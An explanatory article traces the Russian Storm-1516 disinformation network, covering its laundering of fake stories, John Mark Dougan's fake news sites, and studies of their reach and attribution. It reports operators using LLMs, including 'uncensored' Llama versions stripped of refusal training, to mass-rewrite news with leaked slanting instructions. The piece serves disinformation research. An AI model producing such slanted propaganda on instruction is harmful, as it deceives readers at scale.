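# How Clemson researchers traced Russia's Storm-1516 disinformation network to former Internet Research Agency staff

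## What Storm-1516 is and how its stories spread

Storm-1516 is a Russian disinformation operation that has been inventing news stories since at least August 2023. It usually produces short videos in which a supposed witness or insider accuses a Ukrainian or Western public figure of something disgraceful. Obscure news sites then report on the video, influencers repeat the story, and eventually ordinary users share it. Most of the early stories concerned Ukraine and the aid its allies were sending; later ones also targeted elections in the United States and Europe. In the first quarter of 2026, the operation produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

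The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a St Petersburg "troll factory" whose paid staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. Its backer, Yevgeny Prigozhin, also ran the Wagner mercenary group, which he led in a brief mutiny against Russia's military leadership in June 2023. The agency shut down that summer, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August. The earliest Storm-1516 story known to the researchers who first described the operation appeared eight days later, though the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

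The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a part of Prigozhin's network that survived his death, dates from 2021 and calls itself a human rights group. Its head is Mira Terada. Another recurring figure is John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016. Researchers have linked him to DC Weekly, a fake Washington news site. Dougan denies any links to the Russian government. In February 2026, he told NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, that he had "never heard of" Storm.

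The researchers are Darren Linvill, who studies communication, and Patrick Warren, an economist. They direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina. They knew the IRA's habits unusually well because they had collected and sorted about three million tweets from its accounts. In early 2022 they also worked with reporters to investigate a network of about 60 Twitter accounts and over 100 TikTok accounts that praised Putin. ProPublica's *Infamous Russian Troll Farm Appears to Be Source of Anti-Ukraine Propaganda* covers that network. Part of the evidence linking it to the IRA was that the 28 Twitter accounts analyzed posted mostly on Russian working days.

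The Clemson team published its first report on the new operation, *Infektion's Evolution*, on 15 December 2023. Linvill and Warren (2023) described twelve invented stories and how they had spread, but had no name for whoever was responsible. Microsoft's threat analysts supplied the name Storm-1516 in *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), published that April. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for groups its analysts are still investigating. The Clemson team's second report, *Writers of the Storm* (Warren, Linvill and colleagues, 2024), came out in October 2024 and called the operation "tightly connected" to the Foundation.

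Attributing an operation means making a reasoned judgement about who is behind it. That judgement may name only the operator, meaning the person or team that makes the videos or runs a website, or it may also name the organisation that employs them, or a state that pays, directs or merely tolerates them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026), from the alliance-accredited centre in Riga that studies propaganda, sorts the evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual, and treats state responsibility as a spectrum. A domain registration is technical evidence that can identify who set up a website, but not who paid them. The working-day timetable of 2022 was behavioural evidence. Contextual evidence includes the political aims that a story serves, and is usually the easiest to find but the least specific,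 since many people may share an aim.

In an April 2024 report, Microsoft's analysts called Storm-1516 "Russia-affiliated" but did not identify its operator or the organisation behind it. They wrote that the most prolific Russian influence actors now had ties to the Presidential Administration, whereas in 2016 Russia had relied mainly on its intelligence services and the IRA. The report therefore gave readers little reason to look for former IRA staff.

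### One story, followed from start to finish

Linvill and Warren call the operation's method narrative laundering, which means hiding where a false story came from by passing it through a chain of seemingly independent sources. Following earlier writers, they describe it using the three stages of money laundering. Placement is the first posting of the story. Layering moves it through intermediaries towards sources that look more credible. In integration, real people and credible outlets repeat it as their own news.

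The KGB used this technique in 1983, when it planted a letter in *The Patriot*, an Indian newspaper it had set up. The letter claimed that AIDS came from an American military laboratory, and the KGB could then cite the Indian paper in later efforts.

The story that Linvill and Warren followed most closely was about an alleged shopping trip by Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. She accompanied him to the United Nations in New York in September 2023. On 30 September a YouTube account in the name of Marshall Leonard posted a video of a young woman who said she had been an intern at Cartier on Fifth Avenue. The woman said that Zelenska had been rude to her, spent $1.1 million on jewellery and got her fired. She also said she had kept a copy of the receipt, which appeared on screen just long enough for a viewer to take a screenshot. The YouTube account had existed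 since 2020 but had never posted anything else. The video purported to be a recording of the woman's own Instagram post, but her Instagram page was private by the time anyone looked.

The receipt undermined the story because it was dated 22 September, after Zelenska had left New York. Snopes, the fact-checking site, went through her itinerary day by day and found that she had left on the evening of the 20th and was in the Canadian parliament on the 22nd. Some defenders of the story replied that an invoice need not carry the date of the purchase, but her earlier days were full of public engagements. The plot had also been used before, in a nearly identical story about Zelenska in Paris that circulated in December 2022.

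Layering began on 2 October. The earliest article Linvill and Warren found was on NetAfrique, a French-language site in Burkina Faso, and within hours the story was on at least four more African sites. None of them had any evidence beyond the video. The first version in English ran in *The Nation*, a Nigerian paper, which listed it among its "sponsored content". Somebody had therefore probably paid for it, but the label does not identify the buyer. Readers who arrived from social media would not have seen the label. Snopes noticed that *The Nation* and the Zimbabwean site iHarare both credited the reporting to a Boukari Ouédraogo, and that neither explained who this was.

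The next day, 3 October, an account on X called Woke Martin posted the *Nation* article close to a dozen times, always as a reply to a right-leaning account with a large audience. Woke Martin had posted nothing before that week, and all 306 of its followers were empty accounts with default profiles. One of its targets, Lord Bebo, posted a thread about the purchase on 4 October that drew nearly 750,000 views. Linvill and Warren write that "if" the spamming was meant to layer the story, it worked. Their caution is justified, because Lord Bebo could have come across the story in several other places by then.

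On 4 and 5 October, more than three dozen Russian-language outlets, from *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* to RT, carried the story, and all of them cited Nigeria's *The Nation* as the original source. The Russian embassy in London posted a link to the Nigerian article on 5 October. Linvill and Warren think a single actor probably arranged some or many of the Russian-language articles. They may be right, but newsrooms copying one another would also have produced identical citations, and nothing in the report distinguishes between the two explanations.

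DC Weekly had published its own version on 3 October, before the Russian outlets did, so the stages did not happen strictly in order. Linvill and Warren place DC Weekly under integration, the stage in which credible and genuine sources take up a story, because it was the only outlet with an apparent American audience that ran this one. But DC Weekly was a fabrication, with invented reporters and articles that a language model had rewritten from other sites. Linvill and Warren call this "constructed integration" because the operation could not get the story into a real Western newspaper and instead used a fake one it had prepared. Under the stricter definition, integration began on 4 October, when large numbers of real users started to share the story. One account, Megatron, got ten thousand reposts and over a million views that day.

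Linvill and Warren counted well over 20,000 English-language posts. Their main text gives this figure for X alone, but their appendix gives it as a minimum for X, Reddit, YouTube, VK and parts of Facebook and Instagram combined, so the count for X is best treated as approximate. *Newsweek* published a fact check on 5 October.

Two days later the Italian news site Open identified the intern as a student and beauty salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul* says that Open and the BBC identified her with facial-recognition software, and is a little more cautious, calling her "probably" a beautician there. That caution is fair, because face matches can be wrong. If the match is right, the story is false, and whoever made the video was able to find a performer in Russia. Linvill and Warren point out that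 the IRA was based in St Petersburg, but more than five million people live in the city, so living there does not show who hired her.

### Twelve stories and one network

The Cartier story was the third of twelve that Linvill and Warren found among DC Weekly's featured articles. The table gives the date DC Weekly ran each story, the earliest other site in their appendix, and their minimum count of English-language posts over the following month.

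| DC Weekly, 2023 | Invented claim | Earliest other site listed | English posts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Prince Andrew abused children on a visit to Ukraine | News Ghana and The Intel Drop, 31 August | 40,000 |
| 20 September | NATO servicemen raped a Turkish-German woman | On4 TV (Turkey), 19 September | 250 |
| 3 October | Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier | NetAfrique and The Nation, 2 October | 20,000 |
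| 25 October | Ukraine planned to attack the German embassy in Kyiv and blame Russia | Nabd (UAE), 21 October | 160 |
| 30 October | Hamas thanked Ukraine for weapons | The Yemeni Scene, 29 October | 6,000 |
| 4 November | The killer of two Swedish football fans had fought for Ukraine's Azov unit | MuhtwaPlus (Egypt) and Senenews (Senegal), 2 November | 35 |
| 4 November | Zelenska's foundation trafficked children | NetAfrique and Senenews, 3 November | 4,000 |
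| 24 November | Zelenskyy secretly bought two yachts for $75 million | The Islander (Ireland), 21 November | 40,000 |
| 29 November | The US Secret Service was preparing a refuge for Zelenskyy | The Intel Drop and Mainland (Finland), 30 November | 2,000 |
| 29 November | Ukraine gave up farmland for toxic waste in a deal with Alexander Soros | The Nation, 28 November | 200 |
| 1 December | An American charity harvested Ukrainian soldiers' organs | MyNewsGH (Ghana), 28 November | 25 |
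| 8 December | A leaked call exposed Zelenskyy's contempt for his allies | The Nation, 6 December | 850 |

A story usually starts as a witness video on a little-used account, then appears on one or more minor news sites, many of them African or Arabic, then on DC Weekly, and then on social media. Linvill and Warren take the stories' shared themes, route and presence on DC Weekly as strong evidence that a single network produces and distributes them.

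The twelve stories' presence on DC Weekly is weak evidence by itself that they are linked, because the two researchers chose them from that site. The researchers also selected stories that had followed the same route, and left out other material on the site, such as translated Russian news and opinion columns.

The timing and sourcing of the stories are better evidence. DC Weekly ran ten of them between one and four days after the earliest other site, one on the same day, and one, the Secret Service story, a day before any other site on the list. That last story came from a YouTube channel that had 37 subscribers when Linvill and Warren captured it. An unconnected editor might find such a channel once, but doing so repeatedly in a little over three months, each time before the story had found much of an audience, would take remarkable luck. The same intermediaries also recur. Eleven of the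 twelve stories appeared in either *The Nation* or The Intel Drop, a site that the appendix places in Iceland. The appearances in *The Nation* are weaker evidence than they seem, since any customer can buy sponsored space there.

The sequence also varies from story to story. The leaked call was an audio recording with no witness on camera, and DC Weekly never linked to the video behind the toxic-waste story. These differences do little to weaken the argument that one network was behind the stories, which requires only that the twelve stories resemble one another and share an outlet.

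The pattern cannot show who was in charge. A state agency could have worked this way, and so could a private contractor, a group of former IRA employees or a few enthusiasts with funding. Linvill and Warren based the Russian connection on repeated links to known Russian propagandists and official Russian sources, and on the woman in St Petersburg. They concluded that the network was "Russia affiliated" and that DC Weekly had "likely links to the Russian government". They also stressed that its methods differed from the IRA's, because it used few fake accounts and relied mostly on real users to spread its stories, rather than on a troll farm's many false personas. In December 2023, the behavioural evidence therefore pointed to a single network and, if anything, away from the IRA as it was publicly known.

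### How much of the conversation the stories took up

View counts are a poor measure of what these stories achieved, because a million views may be a large or small share of everything people read about Ukraine. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) tried to compare the stories with the whole conversation about Zelenskyy on X.

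The researchers began with a list from Viginum, the French government agency that watches for foreign digital interference. Viginum attributes at least 65 stories to Storm-1516 between July 2023 and December 2024. Of these, 37 target Ukraine and 21 target Zelenskyy or Zelenska personally. The study uses the 11 stories in which the couple buy something extravagant, such as the Cartier jewellery, the yachts, a Bugatti or a French vineyard. Linvill explained the practical advantage of this choice in an interview published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). He said that nobody was using the word "Cartier" about the Zelenskyys before the story came out, but anyone discussing the story had to use it.

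That made counting enough. For each story the team took the number of posts that mentioned both the couple and the story's keywords, and divided it by the number that mentioned the couple at all. They did this for the four weeks before release, the week that began on the day of release, and the four weeks after that, which gives 99 observations. Then they fitted the model

y_it = a_i + B_0·Week0_it + B_1·Week1_it + … + B_4·Week4_it + e_it

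Here y_it is the share for story i in week t, a_i is that story's usual level before release, and each B is the average rise above that level in a given week.

Before release, the share was almost zero. It rose by 7.6 percentage points in the first week, which is the "about 8%" that Linvill quotes. X users posted about the couple an average of some 75,000 times a day over the period, so at that volume the first-week rise would equal roughly 40,000 posts. The rise shrank to about one point in the second week, and by the fourth and fifth weeks the share was indistinguishable from its old level. Google searches followed a similar pattern, with a rise of 5.3 points in the first week and 2.5 in the second.

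A keyword count includes posts that mock or debunk a claim as well as those that endorse it, so Warren and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort a random sample of 40,000 posts by whether they supported the idea that Zelenskyy was corrupt, rebutted it or did neither. Posts alleging corruption rose from about 10% of the conversation to 17% in the week of a release, then fell back. Over the whole period, such posts outnumbered fact checks by more than 27 to one. The sorting was rough. On 299 posts that two people had also coded, the model agreed with them 73% of the time and missed about four in ten of those they had marked as alleging corruption.

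The keyword result is stronger causal evidence than the result for general talk of corruption, because it is hard to think what else could have made thousands of people connect Zelenskyy with a Bugatti in the first week of July 2024. General talk of corruption can rise for other reasons, including real scandals, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes spiked when Storm-1516 had released nothing. Fake accounts might have inflated both measures, but the results held up when the team removed the accounts with the fewest followers.

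The paper is less convincing about stories beyond the 11. Its authors suggest that if the operation's other stories did as well, Storm-1516 held some 7 to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. The 2023 appendix gives reason for doubt, because the operation seems to have done best with stories about purchases. The two in the appendix, about Cartier and the yachts, drew at least 20,000 and 40,000 English posts. Of the other ten stories, six have minimum counts below 1,000, and the organ-harvesting story has 25.

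A share of conversation also doesn't measure belief. Someone who posts about the Bugatti may believe the story, may be mocking it, or may want to attack Zelenskyy and not care whether it is true. Earlier studies of the IRA's Twitter campaigns did look at attitudes and voting, and found no change in either. Warren and colleagues accept this but argue that persuasion may be unnecessary, because politicians who see a subject everywhere may take it for their supporters' opinion and act accordingly. Their example is Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Republican congresswoman who linked to the yacht story while denouncing aid to Ukraine, though she had opposed that aid since well before the story was invented.

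## Who ran the fake news sites and how AI wrote them

DC Weekly claimed on its "About Us" page that it began over twenty years ago as a weekly paper, but Linvill and Warren found that no such paper had existed. The site had seventeen invented reporters, including Jessica Devlin, the "Senior Political Correspondent" whose byline was on the Cartier story. The photographs of Devlin and her colleague Mandy Lewis both showed a real writer, Judy Batalion.

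The domain dcweekly.org became inactive in late 2018 and came back in April 2021. Four details about the relaunched site led Linvill and Warren to John Mark Dougan. Kyle Ehmke, an online threat researcher, had already pointed out similar connections on Twitter.

The most persuasive detail is the IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet. When DC Weekly relaunched, it shared an address with Dougan's personal website, a gossip site about his old sheriff's office, two sites that sold his books, and the site of a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech, among others. The sites Linvill and Warren describe at that address all had ties to Dougan. Commercial hosts often put hundreds of unrelated customers on one server, but in that case most of the sites would have no connection to him.

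DC Weekly and Falcon Eye Tech also shared an SSL certificate, the file a browser needs to open an encrypted connection to a site. Anyone who requests a certificate must prove control of every domain on it, so sites that share one normally have the same administrator. The exception is when a hosting company puts several customers on one certificate. That looks unlikely here because the security company Recorded Future later found a certificate that DC Weekly shared with only two other addresses, one belonging to Falcon Eye Tech and the other to another fake news site.

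The name "Devlin" is weaker evidence. Both sites ran on WordPress, a common publishing program, and the first author on each had that name. It is an ordinary surname, and a developer who copies one site to start another may copy its user accounts too. But copying a site that way requires access to it, so the name still adds some support to the certificate evidence.

The weakest evidence is an early entry in the public register of domain owners, which named "Mark Dugan". Registrars seldom check such names, so an enemy of Dougan's could have entered it. But that person would have had to do so before the site attracted much attention, and would probably have spelled the name correctly.

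Even if all four details are accurate, Dougan could have been only the technician, running a server for somebody else's website. His first explanation was similar. He told the BBC in December 2023 that he had sold the site, could not recall the buyer and had lost the paperwork.

Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, made that explanation harder to believe. The team uses the name CopyCop for the network of AI-written news sites that carries Storm-1516 stories. Its 2024 report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, describes a visitor counter at a Falcon Eye Tech address. Pages on the fake news sites contained a script that sent the counter a record of each visit and the site's number. The analysts tried numbers in sequence, and the counter accepted 1 to 12. DC Weekly was number 1, and the Miami Chronicle and the Boston Times were among the others.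 A stranger who copied a page from DC Weekly would have copied its number too. Since each site had its own number, somebody with access to the counter must have added them one by one.

The analysts also traced part of the network to a server in Moscow. The server had earlier hosted a fake BBC website with an article smearing Mike Wendling, a BBC journalist who had reported on Dougan. An ordinary client of Dougan's would have had little reason to publish that article.

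Dougan's later replies are hard to reconcile. In March 2024, after *The New York Times* reported on the Miami Chronicle and similar sites, he published a rebuttal on DC Weekly, the site he said he had sold. He said he owned the new domains but denied they were part of a Russian operation. When the BBC investigated again that year, he denied any involvement in the websites, according to the Kyiv Independent.

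The evidence that Dougan ran the sites is therefore strong, and includes his own admission. It is much less informative about anyone behind him. Recorded Future judged it "very likely" that somebody operated the network from Russia, but saw only a "realistic possibility" that the Russian government gave it strategy, support or oversight. The certificates and visitor counters also don't show who made the witness videos, which Dougan could have received from someone else.

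### How researchers knew that AI was writing the articles

By mid-November 2023, DC Weekly had published more than 40,000 stories copied from other sites. For most of that time the copying was crude. From late 2021 the stories came mainly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site. DC Weekly replaced the source's name with its own, so a story could mention "DC Weekly's Jim Hoft", although Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit.

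On 20 September 2023, different kinds of stories began to appear, at a rate of over a hundred a day. Linvill and Warren could not find their wording anywhere else. The stories averaged about 200 words, and most had the same pictures as a very similar Fox News story from the same day. This suggested that a language model was rewriting Fox News stories.

Comments left in some of the articles confirmed that AI had been used to write them. In what Linvill and Warren estimate to be under 1% of the articles, the model had added a remark about its instructions and nobody had deleted it. A report on an execution in Florida, for example, ended with a note that it made no mention of Fox News, "as per the given instructions".

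Other leaked instructions called for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, favourable coverage of Republicans, Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis, and unfavourable coverage of Democrats, Joe Biden, big corporations and "big pharma". The model followed these instructions clumsily, adding cynical asides about corporations and drug companies to dozens of stories about the war between Israel and Hamas. On the first day, it turned a weather report about Hurricane Lee into an attack on Fox for "Profiting off Fear and Misery". At least once, the model refused and added a note that it had not followed the "biased preferences" in its instructions.

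Three articles ended with a "Score Explanation" that gave the story's importance as 75. The operator had apparently asked a model to rate Fox News stories before choosing which to publish. Linvill and Warren suggest the operator may have started doing this because of blunders like the hurricane story. The three identical scores don't show the cut-off for publication.

Linvill and Warren also ran the "About Us" page through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. It classified all 17 sentences as AI-written, with more than 90% confidence. Such detectors look for predictable wording and can mistake formulaic human writing for AI output. Even a correct result doesn't show what the operator asked the AI for, as a leaked instruction does.

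The list of instructions is probably real. A language model can invent instructions that nobody gave it, but an invented list would be unlikely to keep mentioning drug companies in stories that had nothing to do with them. Recorded Future also published a nearly identical list in 2024, with Russia and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. among the names to be favoured. On one site aimed at British readers, its analysts found the same prompt in over 90 articles, asking for a rewrite with a conservative stance against the policies of Emmanuel Macron's government.

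The model name given in an article is less reliable evidence. One article from 20 September carried a note crediting "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model", but models have no dependable way to identify themselves. They may repeat a name from their training text, which can include another model's output. GPT-3 was also three years old by then, and OpenAI had released successors. Recorded Future found further signs of OpenAI models in the network's articles in 2024, so OpenAI is a reasonable guess, but the version remains uncertain.

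### What changed when DC Weekly adopted AI

The sudden switch let researchers compare one propaganda site before and after it began using AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a *PNAS Nexus* paper that Linvill and Warren co-wrote, analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The articles came from a nearly complete set of the site's posts, which the team had downloaded before the site was publicly exposed.

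Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as before. The researchers used an earlier, busier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before 20 September. They acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time. That caveat matters because copying a whole article already takes almost no effort, so AI can't save much. A more plausible benefit is that AI let the operator use mainstream sources. Fox News and Russian state media could supply far more material than a few partisan sites, and the model could add the slant and disguise the origin.

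To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as an article's content is divided more evenly among several topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, which the researchers interpret as greater diversity.

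That interpretation is open to doubt, because this kind of average measures how mixed the topics are within each article. A site with one article each on football, tax and Ukraine could score close to zero despite its wide range. Short texts, such as the AI rewrites, also tend to produce more spread-out estimates. The change in sources is better evidence that the site's range grew.

In a second test, the researchers used a language model to score how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted articles from June and October 2023. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The operator may have wanted more crime stories, or the shift may have been an accidental result of using Fox News articles, a possibility Wack and colleagues leave open.

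They also tested whether the AI articles were less convincing. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey service. The analysis covers 880 people, who rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the website on five-point scales. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older ones raised it slightly more, and credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither difference was statistically significant.

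The AI rewrites were not significantly more or less persuasive than the older articles, even though professional writers at RT and The Gateway Pundit had written most of those. But twenty articles on one subject is a small sample, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of article persuade equally well.

Survey participants also had to read what they were given. Outside a survey, the AI articles seem to have attracted little attention. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* reports that they got limited amplification on social media. Their main purpose was probably to make a fake newspaper look active, so that an invented story would pass as an ordinary article.

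### The French sites and the rewriting test

The network registered 120 new websites over three days in May 2024. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), its operators set up more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025, including 141 that posed as French news outlets.

For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 articles from December 2024 to December 2025 on 84 French-language sites in the network. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. They also used a language model to search the propaganda for traces of AI writing and found some on 50 of the 84 sites.

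The traces were comments by the model on its task or source (115 articles), an adopted persona such as an expert with 30 years' experience (81), and stray English (42). Together these articles make up 9% of the collection. The figure is approximate because nobody checked the results against human judgements, and some of the English is poor evidence of AI. "Subscribe to get the latest posts", for example, could come from an ordinary newsletter form. The 115 articles with comments alone make up about 4%, still well above the estimate for DC Weekly, though the two teams searched in different ways.

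The model left a ten-point checklist of its compliance with its instructions at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. It had to extract the original article, rewrite it in French, change the wording but keep the substance, and leave out other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them, and speak well of Putin. The last instruction was not to write about people who were not in the original, which is hard to reconcile with the orders to bring in Macron, Zelenskyy and Putin.

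A single checklist can't prove that the operator gave the same instructions for every article, but the other articles often fit them. One, for example, blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. Only 11% of sentences in the propaganda contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, which would be expected if the model had to remove references to other media. Icard and colleagues recognise that real newspapers differ from propaganda in many other ways, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap.

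It is harder to establish which model wrote the articles. Recorded Future concluded in its 2025 report that the network had moved to "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. These versions have lost most of the training that makes a model refuse requests. One of the clues was an article that gave January 2023 as the limit of the model's knowledge, but what a model writes about that limit is about as unreliable as what it writes about its own name.

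Dougan's statements are better evidence. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an uncensored Llama. That June he told French journalists that he ran his own models, and the footage showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. But Ollama also works with many models besides Llama. Recorded Future's two candidates, Dolphin and Lexi, were just the most popular uncensored versions of Llama that fitted the description.

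Icard and colleagues tested this conclusion with a method called RAIDAR. It relies on the observation that a language model asked to improve a text tends to change machine-written prose less than human prose, presumably because the machine-written text already resembles what it would produce. The test had four steps:

1. Choose a candidate model and have it rewrite every article in both collections seven times, with requests such as "Polish this text in French."
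2. Count the single-character changes needed to turn each original into its rewrite, divide by the length of the longer text, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the two are identical. If the longer text has 1,000 characters and the rewrite needs 300 changes, the score is 0.7.
3. Average the seven scores for each article.
4. Compare the propaganda with the newspaper articles. If the candidate or a close relative wrote the propaganda, the propaganda should have the higher average.

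The researchers tested seven models, including the three Recorded Future had suspected: Dolphin, Lexi and Meta's standard Llama 3.1. As predicted, all three changed the propaganda less than they changed the newspaper articles. The other four were included for comparison. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. But Mistral, a French model, and Zephyr, which derives from Mistral, also changed the propaganda less, and the effect was strongest for Mistral.

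The result is compatible with Llama 3 but doesn't rule out other models. Icard and colleagues suggest that Llama and Mistral models may share a signal because their designs are related, and they also consider it possible that the network used both. Running the same test on French articles known to come from Llama would be a useful check. If Mistral again produced the largest gap, its strong result here would be no reason to suspect that the network used it.

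Even knowing for certain which model was used would do little to identify who was responsible, because anyone can download Llama or Mistral. The move to private models may have made the operator harder to identify, since OpenAI can look up which account sent a prompt, but no outside company keeps such records for a model on a private server. The evidence connecting the AI to Dougan is his own account of how he worked and a chatbot login page that Recorded Future found on darkpulsar.ai, a domain it counts among his personal projects.

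## The link to the Foundation to Battle Injustice and former IRA staff

One of DC Weekly's seventeen invented reporters was "Paul Martin", supposedly an experienced crime investigator. His profile photograph showed George Eliason, an American journalist who reportedly lives in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and whose work has appeared on RT. Linvill and Warren found the same photograph on the website of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, where Mira Terada, the Foundation's head, interviewed Eliason. Their topics included the supposed use of Ukrainian children as test subjects in American-run laboratories.

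The December 2023 report held one more clue to the Foundation, in a footnote. DC Weekly had republished one of the Foundation's reports.

The contact link on Paul Martin's page is stronger evidence than the photograph, which anyone could have copied. It led to Eliason's real X account, and someone who had stolen his picture would be unlikely to link to it. A second reporter, "Nina Foster", was listed with the photograph and email address of Sonja van den Ende, a Dutch journalist who had toured eastern Ukraine as a "foreign observer" of Russia's sham referendum. Linvill and Warren suggest that both journalists may have appeared under their own names on an earlier version of the site, and that whoever rebuilt it forgot to remove all their details. That seems plausible, because DC Weekly still had a "Russian News" section in October 2023 and ran opinion pieces by both of them.

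If so, Eliason wrote for DC Weekly and also gave Terada an interview. A freelancer who appears in many pro-Russian outlets could do both without any contact between DC Weekly and Terada. The republished report is a more direct link, but DC Weekly had copied tens of thousands of articles from other sites without needing a relationship with them. The evidence in 2023 therefore gave reason to look at the Foundation, but did not establish much more. Linvill and Warren only listed it among the Russian-aligned bodies whose material DC Weekly carried.

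### *Writers of the Storm*

Ten months later, the Clemson team made a much stronger claim in *Writers of the Storm*. Warren and colleagues wrote that Storm-1516 and the Foundation behaved too much alike for "accident or simple correlation in aims" to explain it. They offer three forms of evidence, which the abstract does not list. They conclude that the two are "part of a common structure", as quoted in Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024). Within that structure, the Foundation and the lesser-known BRICS Journalist Association maintain a network that distributes both their own material and Storm-1516's.

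The case for a link depends mostly on that shared network. Two propagandists with the same aims will often write about the same subjects, but they have no reason to reach the public through the same obscure websites and accounts. A common organisation is a natural explanation if the accounts carry only these two sources, but the overlap is weak evidence if they carry any pro-Russian material that comes their way.

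One of the shared outlets is The Intel Drop, which claims to be an Icelandic site run by volunteers. It carried at least five of the twelve stories in Clemson's 2023 appendix, and published the first of them, about Prince Andrew, on the same day as DC Weekly. Two years later, *Still marching on(line)*, a study by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues of propaganda about Moldova's 2025 election, listed The Intel Drop as an amplifier of the Foundation. As with DC Weekly, publishing a story this early is better evidence of contact than just publishing it.

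The casting of the videos is more distinctive. According to Defense One, the Clemson team found that Storm-1516 and the Foundation both employed actors from the West African diaspora to play Black Americans. The Cartier "intern" fits this description. Few propagandists would think of this independently, so the similarity suggests a connection. The connection would seem closer if the same person had appeared in videos for both, but the finding is about the type of actor, and two producers in a city like St Petersburg could easily recruit from the same small group of students and migrants.

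Defense One also mentions that the groups invented local news outlets to make their stories look credible. This similarity is the least useful for linking them, because Microsoft described the same practice in April 2024 at Storm-1099, a separate Russian operation better known as Doppelganger. Doppelganger ran forged copies of real newspapers alongside its own brands, such as "50 States of Lie".

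### What the Foundation publishes

Unlike Storm-1516, the Foundation publishes under its own name. Its site carries reports and interviews in English, German, Russian and French, and Terada conducts some of the interviews herself. In one headline, the Foundation accuses Ukraine's military and police of "sadistic torture" of women. Another headline is for a conversation with Stephen Broden, an American pastor and politician, about the deliberate destruction of traditional values.

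The Clemson team sorted the Foundation's reports from April 2021 to March 2024 by theme. Nazari and colleagues reproduce the resulting chart and list five themes: political corruption, political repression, judicial corruption, paedophilia and identity-based discrimination. They point out that the Foundation alternately addresses left-wing and right-wing readers, and infer that it cares less about any one cause than about finding grievances to exploit.

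Some of Storm-1516's early stories fit the list well. The stories about the Cartier jewellery and the yachts allege political corruption, and two others accuse Prince Andrew and Zelenska's foundation of crimes against children. But the stories about the invented plot against the German embassy, the weapons for Hamas and the Azov unit member who killed football fans don't fit any of the five headings without stretching them. The headings are also so broad that much Russian propaganda, and plenty of domestic American politics, would fall under one of them.

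Another limit is that Storm-1516 released its first known story 28 months into the 36-month study, so a total for the whole period mainly describes the Foundation before the operation began. A change in the Foundation's themes in the autumn of 2023, when Storm-1516 appeared, would be much better evidence that one team was planning both.

The Foundation may have written Storm-1516's stories or only helped to spread them, and news coverage can blur the difference. Defense One credits the Foundation with 52 stories between August 2023 and October 2024, including one about Zelenska that drew 52,732 posts on X in a week, or 10.6% of all discussion of her and her husband. But the Clemson team attributed 52 stories to Storm-1516 over the same period, so the article seems to have treated the two as one organisation. If they are one, the attribution is still correct, but the article isn't evidence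 that they are. The percentage is credible, because it implies about 71,000 posts a day about the couple, close to the average of 75,000 in the team's later study.

The Moldovan study is a partial check because it covers a different campaign a year later. Nazari and colleagues started with an article on the fake news site EUfiles that accused Moldova's ruling party of corruption. They listed the accounts that had reposted it, searched those accounts' posts from 19 June to 25 September 2025, and found that the accounts repeated the same Moldovan stories with almost no variation. They conclude that one set of accounts systematically promoted both Storm-1516's articles and the Foundation's.

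The check is not fully independent, since one of the accounts that led the researchers to EUfiles was already on an earlier list of Storm-1516 amplifiers. It does add evidence about how the material is made. EUfiles published around 200 articles in under a week, only one of them original, and stopped publishing a day after that one appeared. The Foundation keeps a permanent website under its own name. Its work also sometimes spreads by a different route. Lucas Leiroz, a Brazilian writer with 474 posts on VT Foreign Policy since September 2023, repeatedly cites the Foundation as a source. EUfiles and the Foundation therefore produce material differently but overlap in distribution. This is consistent with one organisation with two departments, or with two organisations that use the same distributors.

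### Who said "former IRA staff"

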